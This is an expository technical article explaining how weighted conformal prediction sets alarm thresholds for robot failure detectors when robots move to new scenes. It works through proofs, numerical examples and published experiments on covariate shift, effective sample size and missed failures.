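# Weighted Conformal Prediction for Robot Failure Detection in New Scenes

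## How a robot failure detector sets its alarm threshold

Weighted conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses data from one set of conditions to set a threshold meant to maintain a chosen error rate in different conditions. It can be used for robot failure detection, where a program watches a robot at work and raises an alarm when the attempt seems to be going wrong. Engineers tune these alarms in their own laboratories, but the robots then work in kitchens and warehouses that look different. The weighting is meant to correct for this difference, which ordinary conformal prediction, the simpler procedure many recent detectors use, does not do.

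### Policies, rollouts and failure scores

A robot of this kind runs a learned *policy*, a neural network that turns camera images, and often a written instruction, into movements of the arm and gripper. Most of these policies learn by imitating people who steer the robot through a task dozens or hundreds of times. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a large policy that takes images and a written instruction and can attempt many tasks. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task, ending in success or failure. Its *scene* is the physical setting: the room, lighting, objects, background and camera placement.

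VLAs need monitoring because they do much worse on unfamiliar tasks. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates of 80–90% on tasks from the training data and 30–60% on new ones.

A failure detector computes a *failure score* at each moment of a rollout, a number that is higher when failure looks more likely. Detectors differ mainly in how they compute it. SAFE uses a probe, a small network trained on labeled successes and failures to output a score from the VLA's hidden states (the activations inside the model). Other detectors measure action consistency. A policy typically plans a short stretch of movement, executes part of it and plans again. STAC, which Agia, Sinha and colleagues introduced in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024), adds up the disagreement between consecutive plans where they overlap in time. Still others measure how unfamiliar the camera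 images are. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), Römer, Kobras and colleagues train one network to imitate a frozen, randomly initialized one on observations from successful rollouts. Their score is the gap between the two networks' outputs, which grows on unfamiliar observations.

The alarm goes off the first time the failure score exceeds a threshold, and the robot then stops or a person takes over. The *false-alarm rate* is the probability that a successful rollout sets off the alarm, and the *missed-failure rate* is the probability that a failing rollout doesn't. Raising the threshold makes false alarms less common and missed failures more common.

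Most detectors fix the false-alarm rate and accept whatever missed-failure rate results, because fixing the missed-failure rate would require a representative collection of failures. Successful rollouts are easier to collect than failures. Römer and colleagues point out that producing failures endangers the robot and its surroundings, and that there are too many possible failures to label.

### The conformal threshold

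Conformal prediction sets the alarm threshold from a few successful rollouts and bounds the false-alarm rate for any failure score and any distribution of its values.

The procedure first reduces each rollout to one number, the *rollout score*, which is the largest value the failure score reaches at any moment. A rollout sets off the alarm exactly when its rollout score exceeds the threshold, so the reduction doesn't change which rollouts set it off. The reduction also avoids treating neighboring moments as separate samples, which would be invalid because they resemble each other. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) note in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* that with one number per rollout, only whole rollouts have to behave like interchangeable samples.

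Let M successful rollouts that played no part in training the detector serve as *calibration rollouts*, and write α for the false-alarm rate that the engineers will accept. They sort the M rollout scores from smallest to largest and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where

k = ⌈(M + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. If k comes out larger than M, the threshold is infinite and the alarm never sounds.

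The proof that this works needs one assumption, *exchangeability*: the calibration rollouts and the new successful rollout could come in any order without changing their joint distribution. Independent rollouts under the same conditions have this property. Put the new rollout score together with the M calibration scores and rank all M + 1 of them, lowest first. (Suppose there are no ties; ties do not break the bound.) Under exchangeability no rollout is likelier than another to hold a given rank, so the new one has rank 1, 2, and so on up to M + 1 with probability 1/(M + 1) each. Its score exceeds the threshold exactly when at least k calibration scores lie below it, which means a rank of k + 1 or higher. There are M + 1 − k such ranks, and therefore

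P(false alarm) = (M + 1 − k)/(M + 1) = 1 − k/(M + 1) ≤ α.

The last step holds because k is at least (M + 1)(1 − α). Rounding up can put the true probability below α, but by less than 1/(M + 1).

In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) calibrated on 19 successful rollouts for each of four tasks, such as picking up a needle or retracting tissue. With M = 19 and α = 0.05, k = ⌈20 × 0.95⌉ = 19, so the threshold is the largest of the 19 scores. A new success sets off the alarm only if it has the highest score of all 20, which has probability 1/20. With 18 rollouts, k would still be 19 but there would be no 19th score, so 19 is the fewest rollouts that give a finite threshold at this α.

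The failure score in this study came from a world model, a network trained on successful demonstrations to predict how the camera view would change over the next few steps given the commanded movements. With the wrist camera, the detector flagged 2 of 80 held-out successes (2.5%) and detected 95.6% of 320 failed rollouts. Averaged over four training runs with different random seeds, the false-alarm rate was 4.7%, about what the threshold calculation predicts, and the detection rate was 93.4%.

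A finite threshold requires α to be at least 1/(M + 1), so small calibration sets rule out low false-alarm targets. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had only 12 to 14 calibration successes per run on a real robot, and could set no target below about 7%. Agia's Stanford dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), which includes the work on STAC, used the 95th percentile of ten rollouts for a real chair-pushing task. The rank argument cannot support a 5% target with ten rollouts, because even a threshold at the largest score leaves a false-alarm probability of 1/11, or about 9%.

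### Thresholds that change during a rollout

Failure scores tend to drift during a rollout. Römer and colleagues observed that theirs were often smallest at the start, so if a constant threshold is high enough for the late stages, an early failure can raise the score a lot without triggering an alarm. A time-varying band replaces the constant with a curve. In SAFE, the curve at time t is μ_t + h_t, where μ_t is the average failure score of successful rollouts at that time and h_t is a margin that also varies with time.

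To keep the guarantee, the detector uses one part of the calibration set to fix the shape of the curve and the rest to fix its height. It again computes a single number for each rollout in the second part, the largest ratio of the rollout's deviation above the average to the margin. A conformal quantile of these numbers sets the height. By the same rank argument as before, a new successful rollout stays under the whole curve with probability at least 1 − α.

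Taking a separate quantile at each time step does not provide the guarantee, because a successful rollout then has a new chance of triggering a false alarm at every step. In tests by Römer and colleagues, this method flagged 35% of successful rollouts, compared with 16% for the proper band and 13% for a constant threshold.

Whether a band works better than a constant threshold depends on the score. In Huang and colleagues' tests with the wrist camera, the band cut false alarms from 2.5% to zero, but detection fell from 95.6% to 87.5%. With a fixed camera, the band raised detection from 46.2% to 50.6% and false alarms from zero to 5%.

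### What the guarantee covers

The bound applies only to successful rollouts. A detector that drew its failure scores at random would satisfy it and catch about 5% of failures. Huang and colleagues came close to this case when they scored the fixed camera's view by how much the world model's predictions varied. The false-alarm rate was 1.2%, and the detector caught 1.6% of failures. They used the same calibration for the score that caught 95.6% of failures with the wrist camera. Detection depends on the quality of the score, which the conformal threshold does not improve.

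If either of two scores can set off the alarm, and each has a false alarm bound of 5%, the combined bound rises to 10%. Agia accepts the added risk of false alarms and combines STAC with a vision-language model that judges from video whether the robot is making progress. The conformal guarantee covers only STAC. Römer and colleagues raise an alarm only when both their novelty score and a score for uncertainty in the actions exceed their thresholds, which preserves the original bound but makes the detector miss some failures.

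The bound is also an average over calibration sets. Agia notes that the guarantee may fail for the particular calibration rollouts an engineer has, but would hold on average over thousands of repetitions. Under the 19-rollout rule with independent rollouts, the detector's actual false-alarm rate exceeds 10% when all 19 calibration scores fall below the 90th percentile of scores for successful rollouts. That has probability 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.135. So roughly one calibration set in seven produces more than twice the intended 5% rate of false alarms, and about 38% of sets produce a rate above 5%. With 199 rollouts, the standard deviation of the actual rate drops from 4.8 percentage points to 1.5.

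### When the rollouts change

The proof uses exchangeability only once, to show that every rank is equally likely. If successes in a new scene have higher scores than successes in the *source environments*, the scenes where the engineers collected the calibration rollouts, a new successful rollout will rank high more often, and the proof no longer rules out a false-alarm rate as high as 100%. Ward and colleagues list changes in the environment, operator behavior, hardware wear and sensors as reasons why the guarantee does not strictly hold in deployment.

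One of Agia's experiments reached that ceiling. Two simulated robots had to close the lids of a box, and the thresholds came from 50 successful rollouts with boxes of familiar size. Three novelty detectors flagged 2% to 5% of further successes with such boxes. Agia then rescaled the boxes beyond anything in the training data. The policy still succeeded in 41% of attempts, but all three detectors flagged every success. STAC's false alarm rate rose only from 6% to 7%. A score based on how unusual the scene looks is therefore far more vulnerable to scene changes than one based on how the policy behaves, though STAC's stability was only observed on this task and no theorem guarantees it.

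Milder cases are common. Römer and colleagues set false-alarm targets between 1% and 10%, and the 13% and 16% reported above are both higher. Their tests included rollouts under changed conditions, such as blocks of a different size. The guarantee does not cover these changes, which probably explain at least part of the excess.

False alarms can increase even when the scene stays the same. To avoid collecting new calibration rollouts, Agia calibrated the STAC detector on the demonstrations used to train the policy. The false-alarm rate on the policy's successful rollouts rose significantly, though Agia gives no figure. Agia's explanation is that a policy acting on its own makes small errors that lead it into situations the demonstrators never entered. Its predictions are worse there, so the detector's scores rise even when the policy goes on to succeed. Familiarity may also have contributed,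 since a policy probably plans more steadily on the demonstrations it was trained on.

Huang and colleagues found a difference in the opposite direction. They compared demonstrations held out from the detector's training with the policy's successful rollouts, whose median score was 2.2–8.4% lower across all tasks and both cameras. Calibrating on demonstrations would probably have set that threshold too high, causing fewer false alarms but more missed failures. Both results are reasons to calibrate on the policy's own rollouts. The direction of the error depends on the score and the task, so it is hard to correct for a change by intuition.

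Podolinsky and colleagues ran the most systematic test of what happens when exchangeability is broken. Their detector, VLA-TuG, is a probe on the hidden states of a VLA. They ran it 14 times on LIBERO-X, a simulated benchmark of manipulation tasks, each time holding back some tasks, some combinations of skill and object, or an entire skill such as stacking. The calibration sets held 66 to 90 successes and 92 to 120 failures. New tasks are a different change from new scenes, and often a larger one, but they break exchangeability in the same way.

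Because Podolinsky and colleagues had examples of failures, they could calibrate for both false alarms and missed failures, using a method called Learn-then-Test. It tests 181 candidate thresholds against two targets, a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum share of failures detected no later than the moment they occur. With probability at least 90%, every threshold that passes meets both targets on exchangeable rollouts. If none passes, the method abstains. It abstained in 4 to 7 of the 14 runs at false-alarm targets of 15–50%, and in all 14 at a target of 10%.

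On unseen tasks, the false-alarm target still held in 40–86% of the certified runs, compared with 0–21% for the ordinary conformal threshold on the same probe over the same range of targets. These ranges leave out some better results for the older methods. A time-varying band reached 29% at the 15% target, and the ordinary threshold met the 10% target in half of the runs, while Learn-then-Test certified nothing at that target. Podolinsky and colleagues describe these percentages as trends rather than precise rates because several runs use the same unseen tasks.

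The average false-alarm rates behind these shares are more informative:

| False-alarm target | Learn-then-Test: seen tasks | Unseen tasks | Target held on unseen tasks | Ordinary conformal: seen tasks | Unseen tasks | Target held on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5.3% | 9.8% | 86% | 14.2% | 25.8% | 14% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 15.5% | 71% | 19.2% | 37.2% | 21% |
| 25% | 12.4% | 22.7% | 75% | 25.1% | 48.7% | 7% |
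| 30% | 15.2% | 24.5% | 86% | 28.6% | 56.9% | 0% |
| 40% | 24.1% | 43.3% | 60% | 37.6% | 69.8% | 0% |
| 50% | 31.1% | 59.2% | 40% | 46.1% | 79.2% | 0% |

Under both methods, false alarms became roughly one and a half to two times as frequent on unseen tasks. Learn-then-Test stayed within its false-alarm targets more often because its rates started well below them, and it had also excluded the runs it could not certify. However, at the 15% target it caught 27% of failures in time on unseen tasks, compared with 51% for the ordinary threshold. A stricter threshold allows for some increase in false alarms when conditions change, but neither method uses any information about the change, so nobody can tell in advance how strict the threshold needs to be.

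### The proposed repair

Weighted conformal prediction does use such information. It keeps the calibration rollouts and changes how much each one counts. If the robot is going to work in cluttered kitchens, calibration rollouts from cluttered kitchens get large weights and rollouts from a bare laboratory bench get small ones, and the threshold becomes a *weighted quantile*, in which each rollout counts in proportion to its weight. The weights depend on a *covariate* X, some description of the rollout such as its first camera image. The right weight for a rollout with X = x is the *likelihood ratio* w(x): how much more often x occurs in the new scenes than in the source environments. Engineers would estimate it from rollouts in the new scenes whose outcome nobody has labeled, which are far easier to get than labeled ones. (There are other routes. Rajaprakash and colleagues, with their 2026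 detector SAFECAST, change the training and calibration data instead.)

For the reweighted threshold to hold the false-alarm rate near α in a new scene, five premises have to be true together:

1. **Known weights suffice.** If the engineers knew w(x) exactly, and the other conditions held, the weighted quantile would restore the bound that exchangeability gave.
2. **The shift is a covariate shift.** The new scenes change how often each x occurs, while successful rollouts that start from the same x have the same distribution of rollout scores as before.
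3. **The data overlap.** Everything that occurs in the new scenes could also have occurred in the source environments, so that there is something to give weight to.
4. **The weights can be estimated.** Unlabeled rollouts from the new scenes, together with those from the source environments, contain enough information to recover w(x).
5. **The error is small.** Whatever mistakes remain in the estimated weights move the false-alarm rate only slightly away from α.

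## Reweighting calibration rollouts when the likelihood ratio is known

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) proved the first premise, that known weights suffice, in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*. They showed that a weighted quantile of the calibration scores restores the conformal guarantee when the shift is a covariate shift and the likelihood ratio is known. Their result was for prediction intervals, where an error is a true value that falls outside the interval. For a failure detector, an error is a successful rollout that sets off the alarm, but the same mathematics applies.

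### The weighted threshold

Take M successful calibration rollouts from the source environments, with covariates X₁, …, X_M and rollout scores S₁, …, S_M. The robot is about to start a rollout in a new scene, and its covariate is x. Ordinary conformal prediction puts probability mass 1/(M + 1) on each calibration score and the remaining 1/(M + 1) at infinity. The weighted version replaces these equal masses. Write W for the total calibration weight, w(X₁) + … + w(X_M). Then

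mass on S_i = w(X_i) / (W + w(x))

mass at infinity = w(x) / (W + w(x))

and the threshold is the 1 − α quantile of this distribution: the lowest score at which the mass, added up from the bottom, reaches 1 − α. If all M calibration scores together hold less than 1 − α, the threshold is infinite.

The mass at infinity stands in for the new rollout's own score, which is still unknown. The ranking argument behind conformal prediction compares all M + 1 rollouts, so the distribution must include the new one too. In the unweighted case, this is where the "+ 1" in k = ⌈(M + 1)(1 − α)⌉ comes from.

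The theorem assumes that the calibration rollouts are independent draws from the source environments and that the new rollout is an independent draw from the new scenes. It also assumes covariate shift and overlap, the second and third premises. Under these assumptions, a successful rollout in the new scenes exceeds its threshold with probability at most α, for any failure score and any M.

The engineers only need w up to a constant factor, because a constant cancels from both masses. But they need a separate threshold for each rollout, since the masses depend on x. *Improving the Sensitivity of Gravitational Wave Detection with Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2026) makes the same point about its test cases. If X is the first camera image, the detector can compute the threshold before the arm moves. If X only becomes known halfway through a rollout, the detector has no threshold until then.

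### Why these weights are the right ones

Suppose we shuffle the records of all M + 1 rollouts, each with its covariate and score, and forget which one came from the new scenes. If the rollouts are exchangeable, every record is equally likely to be the new one. But under a shift from mostly bright source environments to mostly dim new scenes, a record of a dim room is more likely to be the new one than a record of a bright room.

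Bayes' rule turns the clue into a number. Let p(z) be the probability density of a record z = (x, s) in the source environments and q(z) its density in the new scenes. If record i is the new one, the density of the whole pile is

q(z_i) × ∏_{j≠i} p(z_j) = [q(z_i)/p(z_i)] × ∏_j p(z_j).

The product on the right is the same whichever record is new, so the probability that record i is the new one is proportional to q(z_i)/p(z_i). Under covariate shift, the distribution of scores given x is the same under p and q, so it cancels and the ratio reduces to w(x_i). Dividing by the total weight of all M + 1 records gives the masses defined above.

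Given the shuffled pile, the new rollout's score is therefore a draw from the weighted distribution of the pile's scores, so it exceeds that distribution's 1 − α quantile with probability at most α. This bound holds for every pile, so it also holds on average over piles.

The set of scores includes the new rollout's real score, but the threshold is computed with infinity in its place. This replacement doesn't change whether the alarm is raised. If the real score is above the quantile, raising it to infinity leaves the quantile unchanged. If the real score is at or below the quantile, raising it to infinity cannot lower the quantile, so the real score still doesn't exceed it.

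Tibshirani and colleagues call data of this kind *weighted exchangeable*, meaning that the joint density is the product of one weight function per record and a factor that doesn't depend on the order of the records. Ordinary exchangeability is the case where every weight function equals 1. Barber and Tibshirani (2025), in *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction*, derive a family of conformal methods from the same idea. Each method conditions on partial information about the data, such as the records without their order, and specifies a distribution for the data given that information.

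### An alarm rule

Jin and Candès (2023), in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, put the weighted comparison in the form of a p-value. Their main application was choosing drug candidates, and low scores were the extreme ones. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Beyond Validity*, give the version for anomaly detection, where high scores are suspicious. For a new rollout with covariate x and score S,

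p = (w(x) + total weight of the calibration rollouts with S_i ≥ S) / (W + w(x)).

The detector raises an alarm when p ≤ α, which happens exactly when S exceeds the weighted threshold. During the rollout, S is the highest failure score so far, so S never decreases and p never increases. The alarm sounds the first time p drops to α or below.

Like the ordinary threshold, this rule needs no examples of failure. Jin and Candès cover the case in which the calibration set holds only normal cases, such as legitimate transactions in fraud detection, and they allow the anomalies to follow any distribution. The weights must then be computed from normal cases only. For a robot, w(x) is the frequency of x among successful rollouts in the new scenes, divided by its frequency among successful rollouts in the source environments. If each x leads to success equally often in both places, this ratio is proportional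 to the one for all rollouts, and the constant cancels.

Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, include the weighted p-value in their software package, nonconform. They stress that with correct weights it is valid for a single test. Limiting the share of alarms that are false when screening many rollouts together requires a further procedure, because the p-values share one weighted calibration set and can depend on each other in complicated ways.

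### Dim and bright scenes

Suppose that a robot's scenes are either dim or bright and that nothing else about them matters. Among successful rollouts, dim scenes make up 20% in the source environments and 60% in the new scenes. The likelihood ratio is then 0.6/0.2 = 3 for dim scenes and 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for bright ones. (*Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2024) analyzes this special case, in which the weights depend only on a group label.)

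The engineers have 20 calibration rollouts, 16 bright and 4 dim, and accept a false-alarm rate of α = 0.1. The total calibration weight is

W = 16 × 0.5 + 4 × 3 = 20.

The four dim rollouts hold 12 of these 20 units, or 60%, which matches the new scenes. But the threshold now leans heavily on four rollouts. The *effective sample size* expresses the loss:

n_eff = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 20² / (16 × 0.25 + 4 × 9) = 400/40 = 10.

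By this rule of thumb, the 20 weighted rollouts fix the threshold about as precisely as ten equally weighted ones would.

If the robot starts in a bright scene, the mass at infinity is 0.5/20.5, or 2.4%. An alarm requires p ≤ 0.1, so the numerator of p can be at most 2.05. The new rollout's own weight takes up 0.5 of that, which leaves 1.55 for calibration rollouts that score at least as high as the new one. That is enough for three bright rollouts but not for a single dim one. The threshold is finite whether the highest calibration scores come from bright or dim rollouts. If the top three all come from bright rollouts, it is the fourth-highest score, and if the highest comes from a dim rollout, it is that score.

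If the robot starts in a dim scene, the mass at infinity is 3/23, or about 13%. Even if the failure score rises above every calibration score, p can't fall below 0.13, so it never reaches 0.1. The threshold is infinite, and the alarm can't go off however badly the robot fails.

A finite threshold requires w(x)/(W + w(x)) ≤ α, or equivalently

W ≥ w(x) × (1 − α)/α.

For a dim scene at α = 0.1 the total calibration weight must be at least 27. The weights average 1 over the source environments, so this takes about 27 calibration rollouts. At α = 0.05 the requirement is 57, and for a kind of scene that is ten times as common in the new scenes as in the source environments it is 190. (With w = 1 and α = 0.05 the formula gives 19, the minimum for ordinary conformal prediction.)

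An infinite threshold satisfies the guarantee for every α, because a detector that never raises an alarm has a false-alarm rate of zero. Hennhöfer and Preisach open their paper with the same observation about procedures that never flag anything. Engineers who tested the dim-scene detector only on successful rollouts would find no false alarms and might conclude that the weighting had worked very well.

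Ordinary conformal prediction limits this kind of excess caution. If no scores are tied, its false-alarm rate is less than 1/(M + 1) below α. Tibshirani and colleagues note that a similar limit doesn't seem possible for the weighted version without further conditions on the weights, because a single rollout can have a large share of the total weight.

The engineers also can't leave out the mass at infinity. Suppose that successful dim rollouts always score higher than successful bright ones. Without that mass, the threshold would be the highest of the four dim calibration scores. A new dim success would score above all four with probability 1/5, and dim scenes make up 60% of the new successes, so the false-alarm rate with this calibration set would be 12%, above the 10% target.

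A randomized rule can sound the alarm for a dim rollout that outscores the whole calibration set. Jin and Candès also define a p-value that multiplies the new rollout's weight in the numerator, and the weights of any tied calibration rollouts, by a random number U drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. For such a dim rollout, p = 3U/23, which is at most 0.1 whenever U is at most 0.77, so the alarm sounds in 77% of these cases. The average false-alarm rate then equals α instead of falling below it. *Finite-Sample Optimal Conformal Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (2026) also uses randomization. This is reasonable in statistics, but on a robot it means that two identical rollouts with an extreme score can end differently because of a random draw.

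The detector stops raising alarms first in the scenes with the largest w(x), which are common in deployment but were rare in calibration. If the policy's training data came from the same source environments, it probably included few such scenes, so the policy probably fails more often in them and alarms matter most there.

### Harder scenes raise the threshold

More calibration rollouts make the threshold finite, but it can still be much higher than it would be without weighting. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) illustrates this with two groups. The source data come mostly from the low-scoring group, so the unweighted quantile is too low for new data with more of the high-scoring group, and weighting raises it.

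The dim-scene example shows by how much. Keep the assumption that every successful dim rollout scores higher than every successful bright one. This could happen if the failure score measures how unfamiliar the camera images are. Compare the original 20 calibration rollouts with a set ten times as large, 160 bright and 40 dim:

| Calibration rollouts | Rule | Threshold in a dim scene | False alarms among dim successes | False alarms among all successes in the new scenes |
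|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Unweighted | 2nd-highest score | 40% | 24% |
| 20 | Weighted | Infinite | 0% | 0% |
| 200 | Unweighted | 20th-highest score | 49% | 29% |
| 200 | Weighted | 6th-highest score | 15% | 9% |

In the last row W is 200, so a dim rollout sets off the alarm only if the numerator of p is at most 20.3. Its own weight contributes 3, and the remaining 17.3 is enough for five dim calibration rollouts with higher scores, so the threshold is the sixth-highest score. A new dim success is equally likely to have any of the 41 ranks among the dim rollouts, so it exceeds the threshold with probability 6/41, or 15%. Bright successes never exceed it, so the overall false-alarm rate is 60% of 15%, or 9%.

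The weights bring the false-alarm rate down from 29% to 9%, just under the target. The cost falls on the failures. A dim failure that scores between the 20th-highest and the 6th-highest calibration score would have set off the unweighted alarm, and with weights it passes unnoticed. If the new scenes are harder, the only way to get back to α with the same failure score is to demand a higher value before sounding the alarm, and the missed-failure rate goes up. The theorem puts no limit on how far. (If the new scenes are easier, the weights lower the threshold and the detector catches more failures.)

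The table also shows a false-alarm rate of 15% in dim scenes, which is above α. The theorem allows this because it bounds the average rate over all the new scenes. *Finite-Sample Optimal Conformal Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* states that the guarantee need not hold for every x or for every calibration set. Pournaderi (2026) studies the calibration-set problem in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*.

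Hennhöfer and Preisach measured how many detections are lost when calibration data must be reweighted. In their simulations, each batch of 1,000 cases contained 50 anomalies, and the expected share of false alarms among the flagged cases had to stay below 10%. The calibration data came from a shifted distribution that shared half its probability mass with the target distribution, and the procedure used the exact weights. In one of the designs, where the shifted covariate also contributed to the score, the procedure found 23% of the anomalies with 1,000 shifted calibration points, compared with 56% when the 1,000 points came from the target distribution. With 5,000 points, the gap narrowed to 45% for shifted data and 61% for target data.

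These percentages don't carry over to a robot. Part of the loss came from a random step in the selection procedure that can throw out all the flags in a batch, and a detector that judges one rollout at a time has no such step. Uneven weights contributed to the rest of the loss, and they would affect a robot too.

In another design from the same study, the shifted covariate was unrelated to the score, so a comparison without weights would have remained valid. Weighting still reduced detection power. With 1,000 calibration points, the procedure found at least one anomaly in 48% of batches, against 98% when it calibrated on the target distribution. Similarly, an engineer who includes wall color in X makes the weights more uneven and loses detection power, even if wall color never affects the failure score.

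### The airfoil experiment

Tibshirani and colleagues first demonstrated the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from NASA airfoils. Each measurement had five covariates: sound frequency, angle of attack, chord length, air speed and a thickness measured on the suction side. They wanted an interval around the predicted noise level that would contain the true level 90% of the time.

They repeated the experiment 5,000 times with different random splits. In each trial they fitted a linear regression on a quarter of the data and used the prediction errors on another quarter, about 375 points, for calibration. The remaining half served as test data without a shift. To create a shifted test set, they resampled from that half with probabilities proportional to

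w(x) = exp(x₅ − x₁),

where x₁ is the logarithm of the frequency and x₅ the logarithm of the thickness. This favored low frequencies and large thicknesses, and because they had chosen the formula themselves, they knew the true weights.

Without a shift, ordinary conformal intervals contained the true value 90.2% of the time. On the shifted test set, this fell to 82.2%, so the error rate was almost 18% instead of 10%. Weighting with the true w(x) brought coverage back to 90.8%. The team then estimated the weights without using the formula for w(x), by training a classifier to tell calibration points from shifted test points. This gave 91.0% coverage with either logistic regression or a random forest.

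Coverage varied more from trial to trial for the weighted method on shifted data than for the unweighted method on unshifted data. To test whether the effective sample size, n_eff, explained this, Tibshirani and colleagues ran the unweighted method on unshifted data with only n_eff randomly chosen calibration points. The spread in coverage very closely matched that of the weighted method.

The match won't always be so good. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) compares three shifts that all reduce the effective sample size, n_eff, to 7/16 of the calibration set. At 90% coverage, the variance of the coverage, multiplied by the number of calibration points, was 0.246 when the large weights fell on high scores, 0.206 when the weights were unrelated to the scores, and 0.114 when the large weights fell on low scores. With 200 calibration rollouts, the standard deviations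 are about 3.5, 3.2 and 2.4 percentage points. When a robot moves to harder scenes, the large weights fall on high scores, so n_eff probably makes its threshold look somewhat more reliable than it is. Hennhöfer and Preisach likewise treat n_eff as a diagnostic, since it doesn't depend on where in the range of scores the weight lies.

The airfoil result is good evidence that the theorem works in practice when its premises are true, which the experiment's design ensured. Resampling existing measurements left the relation between covariates and noise unchanged and could not produce covariates unlike those in the original data. The logarithm of the true weights was also linear in the covariates, as logistic regression assumes. The random forest, which does not assume this form, reached the same average coverage from five covariates, although its intervals were much longer in some trials.

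## What has to stay the same between old and new scenes

The design of the airfoil experiment guaranteed the second premise, that the shift is a covariate shift. Nothing guarantees it for a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen, where the plates may be heavier, the table slicker, or the camera tilted. Some of these changes fit the premise and some don't, often depending on what the engineers choose as X.

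### Three ways the rollouts can change

Write P for probabilities in the source environments and Q for probabilities in the new scenes. Every rollout has a covariate X, a rollout score S and an outcome, success or failure. The shift is a *covariate shift* if, for every x,

P(S, outcome | X = x) = Q(S, outcome | X = x).

Only the frequency of each input x may change between old and new scenes. If X is the first camera image, the policy must succeed equally often from the same image in both, and its rollouts from that image must have the same distribution of scores. The overall success rate can still fall sharply under this covariate shift, because difficult scenes may become more common.

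Under this definition, the weights depend on x alone. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that weighting also works for other shifts, but the weights then generally involve how outcomes depend on x in the new scenes, which the engineers don't know. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (Mittal and Gupta, 2026) applies the covariate-shift case to robots and requires X to contain only information available before the outcome.

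Mittal and Gupta tested the idea on 192 one-step movements of a real Franka robot arm. A world model predicted features of the next camera frame, and the score was its prediction error. They sampled small movements more often for calibration and large movements, which had larger errors, more often for testing. Under the strongest shift, ordinary prediction sets with a 90% target contained the true result 55.0% of the time. Using the exact weights raised this to 91.0%. They resampled a fixed pool of recordings, so the error for a given movement could not change.

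In *posterior drift*, each x occurs as often as before, but the probabilities of the outcomes that follow it change. *Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift* (Wang and Qiao, 2025) defines it for classification as a change in the probability of each label given the features. For a robot, this would mean that a first image that used to lead to success nine times in ten now does so five times in ten. A real change of scene can combine posterior drift with covariate shift.

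In *label shift*, only the mix of outcomes changes, and rollouts with a given outcome look the same as before. This is a natural model when the label causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. *Conformal Prediction for Molecular Properties under Label Shift* (2026) corrects for it with weights that depend on the label, which restored the desired coverage. A failure detector doesn't need this correction under pure label shift. Its calibration rollouts are all successes, so they all get the same weight and the ordinary threshold stays valid. If a robot starts to fail twice as often but its successes have the same scores as before, the false-alarm rate doesn't change.

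### Light, friction, cameras and objects

Suppose X is the first camera image and the new scenes have dimmer light. Light doesn't affect how objects move, and the first image shows how dim the scene is. The policy may behave differently in dim light, but that change is the same in old and new scenes that are equally dim. So dimmer light is a covariate shift if the source environments included dim rooms.

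The premise can hold however much a change in lighting hurts the policy, because it only requires the policy to perform as it did before at the same x. Policies differ in how much lighting affects them. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) provides a simulated benchmark with 10,030 altered versions of standard manipulation tasks. On it, a policy called ABot-M0 succeeded in 94.9% of tasks with changed lighting and 65.7% with changed camera viewpoints, according to *RoboSeed* (2026). The policy in *Leap-VLA* (2026) did worse under changed lighting (53.5%) than under changed viewpoints (77.2%).

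Engineers who lack calibration rollouts from dim scenes can't make them by darkening stored images. A different input can change the policy's actions and hidden states, so the score from the original rollout may not apply in dim light. For this reason, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) ran the policy again in every altered scene in *SAFECAST*.

A slippery table that looks like an ordinary one violates the premise. The first image is the same, but objects slide, so both the success rate and the scores can change. *PhyDEX* (2026) describes a deliberate version of this problem, with three 3D-printed cubes that look identical. One is standard, one has a metal insert near a corner, and one is hollow and light and meant to be used with low-friction tape on the gripper. On the light cube, the success rate of ForceVLA, a policy with force sensing, fell from 58% to 40%. Weights based on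 images can't correct for such a change, because the images are as frequent as before. Every weight is therefore 1, and the threshold doesn't change.

False alarms can become more common in new scenes even if the calibration data included slippery tables. Suppose a threshold flags 5% of successful rollouts on ordinary tables and 25% on slippery ones that look the same. If slippery tables account for 10% of successful rollouts in the source environments, the false-alarm rate there is 7%. If they account for 40% in the new scenes, the rate rises to 13%. The premise therefore requires that, among scenes that look the same, the proportions of hidden conditions such as slipperiness stay the same.

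Moving the camera changes the policy's input but not the physical task. In the failures that *LIBERO-Plus* examines, the policy misjudged where the target object was. The first image normally reveals the new viewpoint, so the move can be a covariate shift if the source environments had varied camera placements. If they had only one placement, no old image resembles the new ones and the overlap premise fails. A poor choice of X can also violate the covariate shift assumption. For example, if X is only a list of the objects on the table, it stays the same after the move even though the arm now reaches for the wrong spot.

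*LIBERO-RIG* (2026) measures how much such changes matter by altering the robot's hardware setup but not the tasks. Nine VLAs succeeded in 93–98% of standard rollouts. For the eight that ran on all four task suites, pooled success fell to 76.7% at medium severity and 50.9% at the highest, and changing the camera placement lowered it the most. The benchmark also includes timing faults, such as a delay between camera and arm. This delay doesn't show in a single image, so it doesn't affect the weights, just as the slippery table doesn't.

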